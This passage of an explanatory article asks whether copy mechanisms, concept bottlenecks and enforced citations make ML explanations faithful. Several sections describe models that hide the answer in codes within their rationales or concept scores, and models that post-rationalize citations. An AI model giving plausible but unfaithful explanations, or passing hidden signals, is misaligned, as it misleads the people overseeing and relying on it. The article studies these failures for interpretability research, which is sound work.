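# Making explanations load-bearing: do copy mechanisms, concept bottlenecks and enforced citations guarantee faithfulness?

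## What the design promises and the three ways it can fail

Most modern machine-learning systems compute their outputs through millions or billions of numbers that no person can read. Some systems are designed to first produce something readable, such as a few copied words, a selected passage, a list of named features, a citation or some written reasoning, and then compute their answer from it. This readable part is called the *intermediate* here, and it is *load-bearing* when changing it changes the output. People build such systems hoping that an explanation the system needs in order to work must also be true.

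The standard small example is the bird classifier in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which used 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The first half of the classifier scores each photograph on 112 yes/no attributes, such as whether the bird has black wings. The second half names the species from those 112 scores alone. A birder who thinks the black-wings score is wrong can overwrite it and see whether the answer changes from crow to another species. Changing the intermediate by hand like this is called an *intervention*.

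### Explanations computed afterwards

Researchers more commonly train a system with no readable part and explain it later. For example, they can train a small extra classifier, called a probe, to detect "black wings" from the internal numbers of an ordinary bird classifier. When Koh and colleagues tried this, the probes got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for the models built around the attributes.

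Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report from the company Guide Labs, that a probe shows only that information is present. The classifier may encode wing colour perfectly without using it, and even a better probe would not reveal this.

They find similar gaps in other common methods. Gradients measure how the output responds to an infinitesimal change in the input, while a user mostly wants to know how the output would change without the wing. Blanking out the wing tests that more directly, but if the system wasn't trained on blanked-out images, its output may change more because the image is unfamiliar than because the wing matters. The reasoning a language model writes alongside its answer may sound right but have no connection to the computation that produced the answer. In each case, they argue, the model was never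 trained to have the structure that the method later tries to recover.

Making the system produce the attributes itself does not help if it doesn't use them to predict the species. Suppose a classifier has two parallel outputs, one for the attributes and one for the species, both computed from the photograph. The attributes may all be readable and accurate, but Koh and colleagues note that editing them at test time does not change the predicted species.

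### What the chain guarantees

A load-bearing design arranges the computation as a chain:

input → intermediate → output

The *selector* produces the intermediate from the input, and the *predictor* computes the output from the intermediate. If the predictor has no other access to the input, the design is a *bottleneck*. Write x for the input, z for the intermediate and y for the output. Then

P(y | z, x) = P(y | z).

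Once the intermediate is fixed, the output does not depend on the input. This follows from the architecture, so it holds regardless of the training data or how training went.

This guarantee is real and has practical consequences. Two photographs with identical scores must get the same species, or the same probabilities over species if the predictor is random. The output also cannot contain more information about the photograph than the 112 scores do, because later processing cannot add any. Similarly, in a system that selects words from a review and classifies the review from those words alone, the predictor receives none of the other words.

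The equation doesn't cover two things that matter to a reader of explanations. First, the machine receives z at full numerical precision, whereas a person sees "black wings: yes". Second, the equation doesn't restrict how the selector gets from the photograph to the scores, which it does with an ordinary, unreadable neural network.

### Faithful, plausible, and two ways of being faithful

An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it describes how the system produced its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation for the model's real reasoning, that may be the worst outcome, worse than an explanation nobody believes.

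Checking whether people do better work with the explanations doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show how the system reached any answer. Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of faithfulness tests altogether, because people can only judge whether an explanation looks reasonable.

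Jacovi and Goldberg extend the warning to systems with built-in explanations. They argue that a claim that a system is "inherently interpretable" has to be verified with the same tests that apply to explanations computed afterwards. Researchers had once described attention weights, the numbers a language model uses to weigh the words of its input, as inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on that. Jacovi and Goldberg also think every method will eventually fail a strict yes-or-no standard of faithfulness, because an explanation simplifies and will be wrong somewhere. They ask researchers to assess instead how faithful a method is, for which task and on which inputs.

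A load-bearing intermediate must be faithful in two ways, which Madsen and colleagues call causal and semantic, setting out formal conditions for each. *Causal faithfulness* means that the intermediate affects the output in the way the explanation says. *Semantic faithfulness* means that the human description of the intermediate covers what it encodes. Their example is an internal variable labelled "sports" that also encodes information about gender. Turning the variable down may change the output by exactly the predicted amount, in which case the causal account is correct. But the label is still incomplete, so a person who reads "sports" cannot tell that gender played a part.

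The bottleneck's equation addresses only the causal demand. The architecture can ensure that the number labeled "black wings" feeds into the species prediction, but whether that number represents black wings depends on the data and on what the selector learned, so it can't be determined from the architecture alone.

### A side channel around the intermediate

Give the predictor the 112 scores and also the photograph. It can name the crow from the photograph, and the scores become decoration.

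A *side channel* is a path from input to output that bypasses the intermediate. If one exists, the design is no longer a bottleneck and the equation above fails. Side channels are hard to judge because the intermediate may still have some effect. Intervening on the scores may change the output a little, but the observer cannot tell how much of the answer came through the side channel.

Sometimes the path is hard to spot because it runs beside the readable part. In one variant of the bird classifier, the concept embedding model, the user sees one score per attribute, while the predictor uses a longer vector of numbers behind each score. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested whether the visible scores are enough to reproduce what the model does on CUB, the bird dataset that Koh and colleagues used. With attribute labels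 made separately for each photograph, the model identified the right species 67.5% of the time. A simple classifier using only the visible scores reached 52.2%, about 15 points less. The same kind of classifier reached 68.6% with the hidden vectors, so its simplicity does not explain the shortfall.

They also blurred the body part that each attribute refers to. The predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, but the visible score for the blurred part fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1.

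Systems that cite sources have a side channel by design. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search step fetches documents and places them in the model's input, and the model uses them to answer. *Parametric memory* is what the model learned in training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) combined the two, and the combination beat models that had memory alone, but it also allows an answer to come from either the retrieved documents or parametric memory.

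Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the simplest example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A user asks for the capital of Germany, and the search step returns a document stating that it is Berlin. The model can take the answer from the document and cite it, or it can produce "Berlin" from memory and then cite the document because it agrees. They call the second case post-rationalization. The answer and citation are identical in both cases, so checking that the document supports the answer is worth doing but cannot show how the model produced it.

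### Leakage inside the intermediate

A selector sends the predictor a single comma when the review is negative and a single full stop when it is positive. The predictor receives only this selected text and classifies every review correctly.

This example is slightly adapted from *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019). *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives another, in which the selector keeps the first word of the text for one class and the last word for the other. In both cases the bottleneck is intact, because only the selected text determines the output. But the reader takes the selection for evidence when it works as a code.

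*Leakage* is information that the intermediate carries beyond its human description. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls leakage in selected text "Trojan explanations" and lists more ways that selected text can leak information: the number of capital letters, the distance between dashes, or the absence of evidence for the other classes. No complete list is possible, because what counts as a code depends on what the reader expects the selection to mean.

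Scores leak more easily than words. Suppose the score for black wings is 0.81 for one species and 0.84 for another. A person reads "yes" both times. A predictor can use the second decimal, which alone is enough to tell ten classes apart. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, puts the condition formally. Let C be the true value of an attribute, Ĉ the model's representation of it and Y the label. The attribute leaks information about the task when

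I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity tells about another. In words, the model's version of "black wings" reveals more about the species than the actual colour of the wings does. Espinosa Zarlenga does not think this is always bad. If the list of attributes leaves out something essential, a model may need some leakage to be accurate at all.

Training usually rewards a score for predicting its attribute well. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, observe that nothing in this reward keeps other information out. In the worst case, the component for black wings could encode the entire photograph and still predict black wings perfectly. Their title overstates a little, since the wiring does cut the direct path from the photograph to the final prediction, but they are right that it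 does not limit what information passes through the components.

### An answer settled before the intermediate exists

A film review reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector classifies it as negative because of the word "Iran" and passes "disappointed" to the predictor.

Jacovi and Goldberg call this the dominant selector. In their account, the selector bases its decision on one piece of text and passes on another that reliably leads the predictor to the same result. This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose that "Iran" happened to go with negative reviews in the training data more reliably than "disappointed" did, and that the builders also trained the selector to imitate people's highlighting, which marks "disappointed". The selector then does well at both predicting the label and matching the highlights by basing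 its decision on "Iran" and showing "disappointed".

This case doesn't require a code. The word is in the review, the predictor uses it, and it means what it seems to mean. An intervention would confirm that removing the word changes the output. But the reason the review was classified as negative lies in an earlier part of the system, for which there is no explanation.

The bird classifier can do the same by recognising the species first and then predicting the attributes that species usually has. Because the original annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues set the training labels by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow photograph is labelled "black wings", even if the wings are out of sight. A model that identifies the species can therefore score 100% on the attributes without detecting any of them.

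There is decent evidence that models do this to some extent. Saralajew and colleagues compared the majority-vote labels with annotators' records for each photograph and found that they agreed on only about 82% of photograph-attribute pairs. A model that reported what was visible would therefore score about 82% against the majority-vote labels, but ordinary bottleneck models score about 95%. The researchers also tested a version of the classifier that computes each score from one small patch of the image, which let them trace where the score came from. The patch lay near the right part 80% of the time for head attributes but only 21% of the time for wing attributes. Wing scores came mostly from the head, which is the part that best identifies the species. When they trained the same model on labels made for each photograph, the figure for wings rose to 39%.

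This evidence shows that the "black wings" score is often not based on the wings, which is enough to undermine a manual correction. A birder who looks at the wing and disagrees will change the score, but the predictor learned in training to treat that score as evidence about the species as a whole. Saralajew and colleagues make this argument without having tested interventions directly, so how much harm the problem does in practice remains open. The evidence also doesn't show that the network forms a finished species label before it forms the attributes.

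*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) argues that a sufficiently powerful selector can always make the prediction itself and pass it on to the predictor, and that if nobody understands why it selected these words, accepting them at face value is hardly different from accepting the answer of an unexplained model. That seems right if the user wants to know why the model gave this answer, but too strong for other questions. In a true bottleneck, the user still learns what input the predictor received and can test what it does with a different one.

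### How much room there is to hide

A hidden message would take up little of the intermediate. A choice among N equally likely possibilities carries log₂ N bits, so a label with ten classes needs log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Any intermediate with more capacity than that can hold the whole answer.

| What passes through | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One citation among five documents | 5 | 2.3 |
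| A ten-class label | 10 | 3.3 |
| Ten yes/no concepts | 1,024 | 10 |
| Ten words chosen out of 100 | about 17 trillion | about 44 |
| Ten scores stored as 32-bit numbers | up to 2³²⁰ | up to 320 |

The row for the ten words counts only *which* positions the selector can pick, not what the words mean. If the 17 trillion possible selections were split evenly among ten labels, each label would have 1.7 trillion. A selector under pressure to pick sensible-looking words would still have plenty of such selections for every label, so a code need not look as odd as a lone comma.

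Rounding scores to yes or no cuts the channel from 320 bits to 10 in this example, which is still three times what the label requires. In the bird classifier, identifying a species takes 7.6 bits, and the 112 yes/no attributes can carry up to 112. Saralajew and colleagues found that rounding hardly mattered when training used the majority-vote labels. A simple classifier recovered the species from the concept embedding model's scores 69.7% of the time before rounding and 69.5% after. Rounding preserves each species' distinct pattern of attributes.

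A single citation is the only intermediate in the table that carries too few bits to encode the label. Two sentences with one citation each could already carry 4.6 bits, but the number of bits matters less in a citing system, because the model can produce the answer from parametric memory without using the citation.

These figures measure the capacity for leakage and do not prove that any occurs. The attributes must carry 3.3 bits about a ten-class label to determine it, so a channel too narrow to hide the answer would also be too narrow to work as intended. Even if the attributes could encode a hidden answer, training may not have found a way to do so. Jacovi and Goldberg checked several systems that classify text from selected words by training a separate model to guess each system's decision from only the positions of those words. On IMDB film reviews, the guesses were right 69% of the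 time for one system and 54% for another, where chance is 50%. The positions therefore carried some information about the answer, but Jacovi and Goldberg say plainly that the experiment does not settle whether the predictors used it.

A more telling comparison is between a bottleneck model's accuracy and the accuracy possible from the annotated concepts alone. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on only the annotators' yes/no answers for each photograph. The best classifier named the right species 37.5% of the time, while widely used bottleneck models are reported to exceed 70%, so something other than the annotated attributes accounts for the difference. Not all of the difference need be leakage, because only one person annotated each photograph, and a model can detect shades of blackish on a wing that a yes/no answer doesn't record.

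## Making the output copy from its source

The most direct way to make a readable part load-bearing is to build the output from pieces of the input. If a summariser can only copy words from an article, a reader can trace every word of the summary to its place in the article, and the summariser can't introduce a misspelled name or a number that the article doesn't contain.

### Attention as the output

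A network that turns one sequence into another usually has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the input and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each position. The decoder then writes the output one word at a time. At each step, an attention mechanism gives every input position a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the decoder receives the weighted average of the vectors. It uses that average and its own state to compute a probability for each word in a fixed vocabulary.

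Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015), in *Pointer Networks*, dropped the average and the vocabulary and used the weights themselves as the output. Write eⱼ for the vector at input position j and dᵢ for the decoder's state at step i. The network scores each position by

uⱼ = vᵀ tanh(W₁eⱼ + W₂dᵢ),

where v, W₁ and W₂ hold numbers learned in training. It turns the scores into probabilities,

p(j) = exp(uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(uₖ),

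and outputs the element at the position it picks.

The idea came from a geometry problem. Given a set of points, the network had to list the ones that a rubber band stretched around the whole set would touch. Vinyals's team found that an ordinary attention model already put its weight on the right answer. On sets of 50 points, that model listed exactly the right points 38.9% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the pointer network.

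The architecture guarantees that every point in the answer is one of the input points. A network that predicted coordinates directly could return a location near an input point but not on it. But the answer can still be wrong. After training on sets of 5 to 50 points, the network got the complete answer right for only 1.3% of sets of 500 points, though its outlines still covered 99.2% of the correct area.

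### Copying mixed with writing

Summaries often need words that the article lacks. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, therefore built a *pointer-generator*, which can copy a word or write one from its vocabulary. At each step the network computes a number p_gen between 0 and 1, and the probability of the next word w is

P(w) = p_gen · P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) · Σ aᵢ,

where P_vocab(w) is the probability of w in a fixed vocabulary, aᵢ is the attention on position i, and the sum runs over the positions where w occurs.

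Suppose that "Nigeria" occurs twice in an article, with attention 0.4 and 0.3, that p_gen is 0.2, and that P_vocab("Nigeria") is 0.05. Then

P("Nigeria") = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.01 + 0.56 = 0.57,

and about 98% of the word's probability comes from copying. If the vocabulary lacks the surname "Buhari", the first term for that word is zero. Attention of 0.1 still gives it a probability of 0.08, whereas a network without the copying term could not write the name at all.

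Now suppose p_gen is 0.6, P_vocab("Nigeria") is 0.5 and the attention on the two occurrences adds up to 0.3. The probability is 0.30 + 0.12 = 0.42, and 71% of it comes from the vocabulary. In both cases, a reader sees the same word and can find it in the article.

See and colleagues trained their network on about 287,000 news stories with summaries. During training, the average p_gen rose from about 0.30 to 0.53, so the network first learned mostly to copy and later generated words about half the time. On new articles, the average fell to 0.17. They think this is because the network received the correct previous word at every step in training but had to rely on its own previous word at test time. In *Point-less*, Boutkan (2019) suggests that the network also learns to use the pointer early and the generator never gets enough training. This probably isn't the full explanation, since the average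 p_gen rose to 0.53 during training.

In testing, the network copied whole sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human summaries. Its p_gen was highest at the beginnings of sentences, at the joins between copied fragments, and at full stops that cut a copied sentence short. So the vocabulary had most influence over where a quotation starts and ends and what it is joined to.

### Where a word came from and why

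The vocabulary term is a side channel. The network computes P_vocab from the weighted average and the decoder's state, both of which depend on the article, so the article can affect a word even when the network copies nothing. For example, a summary may use "beat" because the article contains "victorious" and "win". For words that occur in the article, a builder can log the two terms of the equation and see how much each contributed. The builder can also fix p_gen at 0, which closes the channel but leaves the network unable to write "beat".

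A second gap remains even then. The encoder reads the article in both directions, so the vector at each position already mixes in information about the words before and after it. The network uses these mixed vectors to choose a position and then outputs the plain word that stands there. The pointer therefore gives the right location, but the reason for choosing it may lie anywhere in the article. (A selector trained to classify text can use the same freedom to pick words that encode the label.)

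Even the location can be ambiguous, because the equation adds up the attention on every occurrence of a word, and See and colleagues observed that the network often attended to several occurrences at once. In *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention*, Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan (2019) found that pointer-generator summaries were mostly copied but still contained factual errors. They attribute the errors to attention moving wrongly between parts of the article.

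### The dispute over attention

A well-known dispute over whether attention weights explain an output was mostly about classifiers. In those classifiers, the weights only produce an average, and a further layer computes the answer from it.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the output after deleting the word. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the words in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On IMDB film reviews, attention correlated at about 0.37 with the gradients and 0.30 with the effects of deletion. When they replaced the encoder with one that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65.

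They then changed the weights while keeping the position vectors fixed. In one negative review, the model had put much of its attention on "waste". Different weights that favoured "was" gave the same output, and shuffling the weights at random typically moved the output by only 0.006. They found many such cases in other datasets too. The clearest exception was diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words strongly indicate a positive case and shuffling changed the positive predictions a lot. They explain the general result by suggesting that the vector at "was" may already contain information about the whole review, so a heat map over the words can mislead.

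Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained model had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for the weights separately for each text, after disconnecting them from the part of the network that computes attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

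In their own experiments, they first gave every word equal weight and measured performance by F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On a news dataset, F1 barely moved, from 0.964 to 0.960. That task doesn't need attention, so we learn little about attention by shuffling it there. On the diabetes notes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the models from eight random starting points and found that, for some kinds of text, the attention weights varied widely without anyone trying to change them.

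Next they trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. This worked on all four datasets they tried, so alternative explanations do exist even under their stricter conditions. Finally, they passed various sets of weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation:

| Weights given to the simple network | F1, IMDB reviews | F1, diabetes notes |
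|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| From the original attention model | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| From the model trained to attend elsewhere | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original weights evidently contain information about which words matter, but this doesn't show that the model made its prediction because of those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say their results should give pause to anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that people who want to know how much each input word matters should use methods designed to measure this, such as gradients, instead of attention.

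Part of the dispute doesn't apply to a pure pointer network, because its weights determine which word it outputs. Moving weight from "waste" to "was" changes the output word, whereas it might leave an average almost unchanged. *A Structural Model for Contextual Code Changes* (2020) makes the related point that each pointing step has a correct answer that training can aim for, while an attention distribution inside a model is usually neither correct nor incorrect.

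The argument about mixed vectors still applies in full, because a pointer chooses among the same kind of vectors. The pointer-generator uses one set of weights both to copy and to form the average behind P_vocab, so the original doubt also applies to every word it writes from the vocabulary, though neither side tested summarisers.

### Copying and recall inside language models

Today's language models generally choose every word or word fragment (a *token*) from a vocabulary, with no separate pointer for copying. They copy through attention heads, small units within each layer that move information from earlier positions to the current one. Copying can then conflict with parametric memory, the information stored in the model's weights during training.

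Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) set up this conflict 10,000 times in *Competition of Mechanisms*. A typical prompt redefines the iPhone as a Google product and then ends with "iPhone was developed by" for the model to complete. GPT-2, a small model, completed every sentence correctly without the false statement, but favoured the false answer in 96% of cases when the statement was included.

The most active heads all attended to "Google". Those that helped "Apple" did so mostly by making "Google" less likely. An attention map would therefore highlight the same word whether a head was promoting the copy or suppressing it.

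Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies*, repeated these experiments and then put true statements in the prompt. Strengthening the supposedly factual heads also suppressed the correct answer, which suggests that these heads inhibit copying in general rather than detect falsehood. Their effect also varied between subject areas. Both teams studied GPT-2 and a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which are old and small by current standards, and used prompts that strongly encouraged copying. The 96% figure therefore shouldn't be assumed to apply to current systems.

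Newer models show the same difficulty in another form. Suppose a text says that a technician thought *he* had been having a bad day, and the model later refers to the technician as "he". The word looks copied from the text. The model may have linked it to the technician, repeated the most recent pronoun, or relied on a stereotype about technicians from its training.

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, built test sentences in which these routes lead to different pronouns and transplanted internal activity from one sentence to another. All three routes affected the output. A simple combination of them closely reproduced the pronoun probabilities of ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and recency and stereotype contributed most to it. In one 7-billion-parameter model, switching off a single head that copied recent pronouns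 raised accuracy from 46% to 90% on 50 test sentences. A correct pronoun is therefore poor evidence that the model used the sentence that justifies it.

### Constraining a language model to copy

Language models also make mistakes when a user plainly asks for an exact copy. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Copying Is Hard* with clauses from company contracts, passages from medical papers, Python code and random sequences in the style of security keys. Three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters matched the target character for character 51.9% of the time on average. Some errors were small substitutions, such as "Ipv" for "IPv" in the middle of a key. In others, the model stopped too early or continued past the end of the passage.

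Their remedy, CopyGen, leaves the language model unchanged and adds three small trained components that control copying:

1. **Start.** The program finds the longest stretch at the end of the output so far that also appears in the source. If it is long enough, a trained component uses its length and the model's internal state to decide whether to begin copying.
2. **Propose.** A second component predicts how many of the source's next tokens to copy.
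3. **Verify.** The model scores the proposed tokens one by one. For each, the program computes Δ, the score of the source token minus the best score of any other token. A third component adds a correction b, and the program keeps the tokens up to the first one for which Δ + b is not above zero.

In the "IPv" case, Δ was just below zero, and the correction raised it enough for the right token to pass. Near the end of a passage, the correction usually lowers Δ and stops the copying. The table gives the percentage of exact copies, averaged over the three models, with and without CopyGen and with and without finetuning (further training of the language model on the task).

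| Task | Ordinary decoding | CopyGen | Finetuned | Finetuned with CopyGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13.7 | 23.6 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| Medical papers | 62.3 | 86.4 | 90.6 | 90.8 |
| Code | 76.9 | 82.7 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| Random keys | 54.5 | 88.4 | 81.3 | 95.7 |
| Average | 51.9 | 70.3 | 91.3 | 95.2 |

CopyGen clearly helps an unmodified model. After finetuning, almost all of its benefit is on the random keys, and it adds next to nothing on contracts. It also makes copying much faster because it can output a long passage in one step. The strongest large model in the tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, copied 56.0% of the contract clauses exactly, so size alone did not solve the problem there. Zhang and colleagues did not test the best closed models.

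Simply forcing the output to follow the source worked badly. A rule that always copied the longest matching continuation averaged 26.3% and never got a contract clause right. A pointer-generator that copies whole spans averaged 32.1%. Both scored well below ordinary decoding because, although they could reproduce the source, they often started or stopped copying in the wrong place.

In copy mode, CopyGen's output is verbatim by construction, which is useful when an exact quotation has to serve as a citation. But the copy mechanism is not a bottleneck, because the model writes freely outside copy mode, and even the decision to copy depends on internal state that we can't read.

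### References that a program fills in

When the source is a table or other structured data, the model doesn't have to copy values itself. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduces SymGen, in which a language model writes field names in place of values. When reporting on a basketball game from its statistics, for example, the model writes a reference to the field `visitor.city` instead of "Portland". An ordinary program then looks up the value and inserts it, so the model can't mistype it. A reader can hover over "30" in the report to see which field it came from. In a study with human readers, SymGen cut the average time needed to check a text by 20%.

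A reference may be wrong even when the value is right. If two players each scored 30 points, a reference to the wrong player still prints "30". Three of the researchers therefore checked the references in 20 game reports by hand and judged 99.8% of them correct for GPT-3.5 and 99.5% for GPT-4. For comparison, they searched the finished reports for values that appeared in the table and linked each one to a matching field. This was much less accurate than having the model reference a field as it writes, with only 35% and 46% of the links correct.

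The words between the references are again a side channel, because the model reads the whole table and can write "beat" without referring to anything. If someone swaps the two teams' scores in the table and runs only the program that fills in the values, the numbers in the report change places, but the sentence still names the same winner.

In one variant, GPT-4 first writes an ordinary report and then rewrites it with references. This comes close to post-rationalization because the model generates the content before it refers to any field, although the inserted values still come from the table.

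Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also tested data that contradicts what a model remembers, using real and altered biographies of famous scientists. They had GPT-3.5 write obituaries, then answer a question about each given fact using only the finished text. The score is the percentage of answers that exactly matched the data. Without examples in the prompt, SymGen scored 71.8% and ordinary writing 69.1%. With two examples, ordinary writing was slightly ahead, at 79.3% to 78.6%. The researchers suggest that SymGen's texts left out slightly more facts. The program guarantees a value only if the model refers to its field.

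### Exact words that mislead

A contract might say, "The supplier may terminate this agreement at any time if the customer has failed to pay for ninety days." When a user asks when the supplier can end the agreement, the system might copy only, "The supplier may terminate this agreement at any time."

The copy matches the source character for character, and all nine pointers lead to the right positions. Changing "supplier" to "vendor" in the clause changes the answer, so the copied text is load-bearing. But the answer omits a condition in the clause, and so gives the supplier an unconditional right. Changing the omitted words would reveal the problem. If "ninety days" becomes "ten years" and the system still copies the same nine words, the condition has no effect on the answer.

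Zhang and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. They asked a model for the full procedure researchers had used to introduce genetic material into cells. The model copied only the first sentence and left out the next, which described how the researchers had treated the control cells. The benchmark counts this as an error because the benchmark includes the complete target passage, but an ordinary user has nothing to compare the answer with.

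Joining two exact copies can also create a false statement. See and colleagues print a summary in which Nigeria's new president plans to "aggressively fight corruption in the northeast part of nigeria". Both fragments appear word for word in the article, but there he plans to fight corruption that has long plagued the country, and the northeast comes up in the next sentence, which is about curbing violence. The caption calls the summary accurate but repetitive, so the error is evidently easy to miss.

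Zhang and colleagues warn that more reliable copying could make users overconfident in text that the system has selected wrongly. But pointers also make such mistakes easier to find, provided the system displays the surrounding text and the reader looks at it. For example, a reader who follows a pointer to the ninth word of the contract clause can go on to read the tenth.

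## Selecting the evidence before predicting

A pointer shows where a copied word came from but not why the network chose it. This gap matters more when the copied words serve as evidence for a decision, as in a *select-then-predict* model. There, a selector keeps some of the words in a text, usually called a *rationale*, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a model of this kind on beer reviews whose writers had rated each beer's look, smell and palate. If the model predicts a high rating for look, it should keep a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The model learns from only the reviews and ratings, without such phrases marked, so the training objective has to make it choose well.

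Write zₜ = 1 if the selector keeps word t and zₜ = 0 if it drops it. For a review with true rating y and predicted rating ŷ, the cost is

(ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|.

The first term is the prediction error, which is low only if the predictor can work out the rating from the words it receives. The second adds λ₁ for each kept word. The third adds λ₂ each time the selection starts or stops, which favours phrases over scattered words. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ when they tested the selections. Three neighbouring words in the middle of a review then add 3λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 7λ₁, while three scattered words add 3λ₁ + 6λ₂ = 15λ₁.

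The selector computes a probability of keeping each word. During training, the program samples selections from these probabilities, runs the predictor on them and makes those that give a lower loss more likely. The predictor learns from the same samples, so the two parts adapt to each other.

In about 1,000 reviews, people had marked which sentences discuss each aspect. To explain the rating for look, the selector kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those were in sentences marked as discussing look. Picking words by attention weight reached 80.6%. For palate, the selector reached 80.2% and attention 65.3%. These good results show only that the selector takes words from the right part of the review. Its choice of words within that part could still act as a signal to the predictor.

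### One word for positive, two for negative

The cost has no term for what the kept words mean. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* exploits this with a simple recipe for classifying film reviews:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on complete reviews.
2. Build a selector that runs this classifier and keeps the first word of the review if the verdict is positive, or the first two words if it is negative.
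3. Train a predictor to reproduce the verdict from the kept words.

Suppose every review begins "The film", and the selector picks out "The" when its hidden classifier judges a review positive and "The film" when it judges it negative. The predictor can then match the hidden classifier's accuracy just by counting the selected words. The selection is also short and unbroken, so it incurs almost no penalty for length or gaps. Changing "film" to "book" in the selection has no effect, while deleting it turns a negative verdict positive. The prediction depends on the selection, and the predictor sees nothing else, yet the selected words don't explain why the review was judged positive or negative.

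A reader would notice this particular code, but it is easy to disguise, because a positive or negative verdict needs only one bit and even a short selection can carry many. The selector could run the hidden classifier, then keep the three most positive words in the review if the verdict is positive, or the three most negative if it is negative. A builder could then train a single network to imitate the classifier and selector together, so that no separate classifier is visible. The selections would look excellent, but the reader would learn nothing more about how the model reached its verdict.

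Training can favour such codes. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied selectors and predictors trained together under a penalty that grows with the size of the selection. They proved that if the input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are classes, the best solution keeps at most one feature, whose position encodes the class for the predictor. The penalty is meant to make selections readable, but it rewards the model for selections that are meaningless as explanations. The proof concerns the best possible solution, which training may not find.

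### Codes in trained models

In training, a selector sometimes learns to signal the answer through its choice of inputs. Jethani and colleagues trained an existing select-then-predict method, L2X, on handwritten digits and allowed it to keep one pixel out of 784. Its predictor named the right digit 96.0% of the time. Given the same single pixels, a predictor trained separately from the selector was right 11.4% of the time, close to chance for ten digits. Nearly all the information about the digit was therefore in the pixel's position rather than its value.

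Codes are harder to prove in text. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* trained the 2016 model to judge a beer's look and penalised selections with more than three pieces or more than 20% of the words. The model mostly kept colour words. For example, it kept "dark-brown/black color" from a review that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so the researchers think the selector used some colours to signal a positive rating and others a negative one. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full text. These results suggest a code, but colour is also real evidence about how a beer looks, and a selector that simply chose poor evidence would lower accuracy too.

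Jacovi and Goldberg looked for traces of such Trojan explanations in punctuation. They trained a small classifier to guess the model's decision from the length of each selection and its counts of commas, full stops, dashes, capital letters and similar features. For the 2016 model on IMDB film reviews, the guesses were right 57.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% using the same features of the full reviews. Selecting words had therefore made these features more informative about the decision. On a news dataset with four topics, accuracy rose from 41.4% with the full text to 46.8% with the selections. Like their test of word positions, this shows that a signal exists but not that the predictor uses it.

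People also cannot work out what real selectors are doing. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* replaced single words in film reviews with near-synonyms, such as "writer" with "author", and considered only replacements that left the prediction unchanged. The selection still changed in about 23% of cases for a model of the 2016 type and 34% for a newer one. In the newer model, about 70% of the changes were to words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who knew machine learning then saw ten examples of a model's selections and tried to match further selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, about what guessing would achieve. Unstable selections would make a code very hard to spot, though they don't prove that a model uses one.

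### Training the selector first

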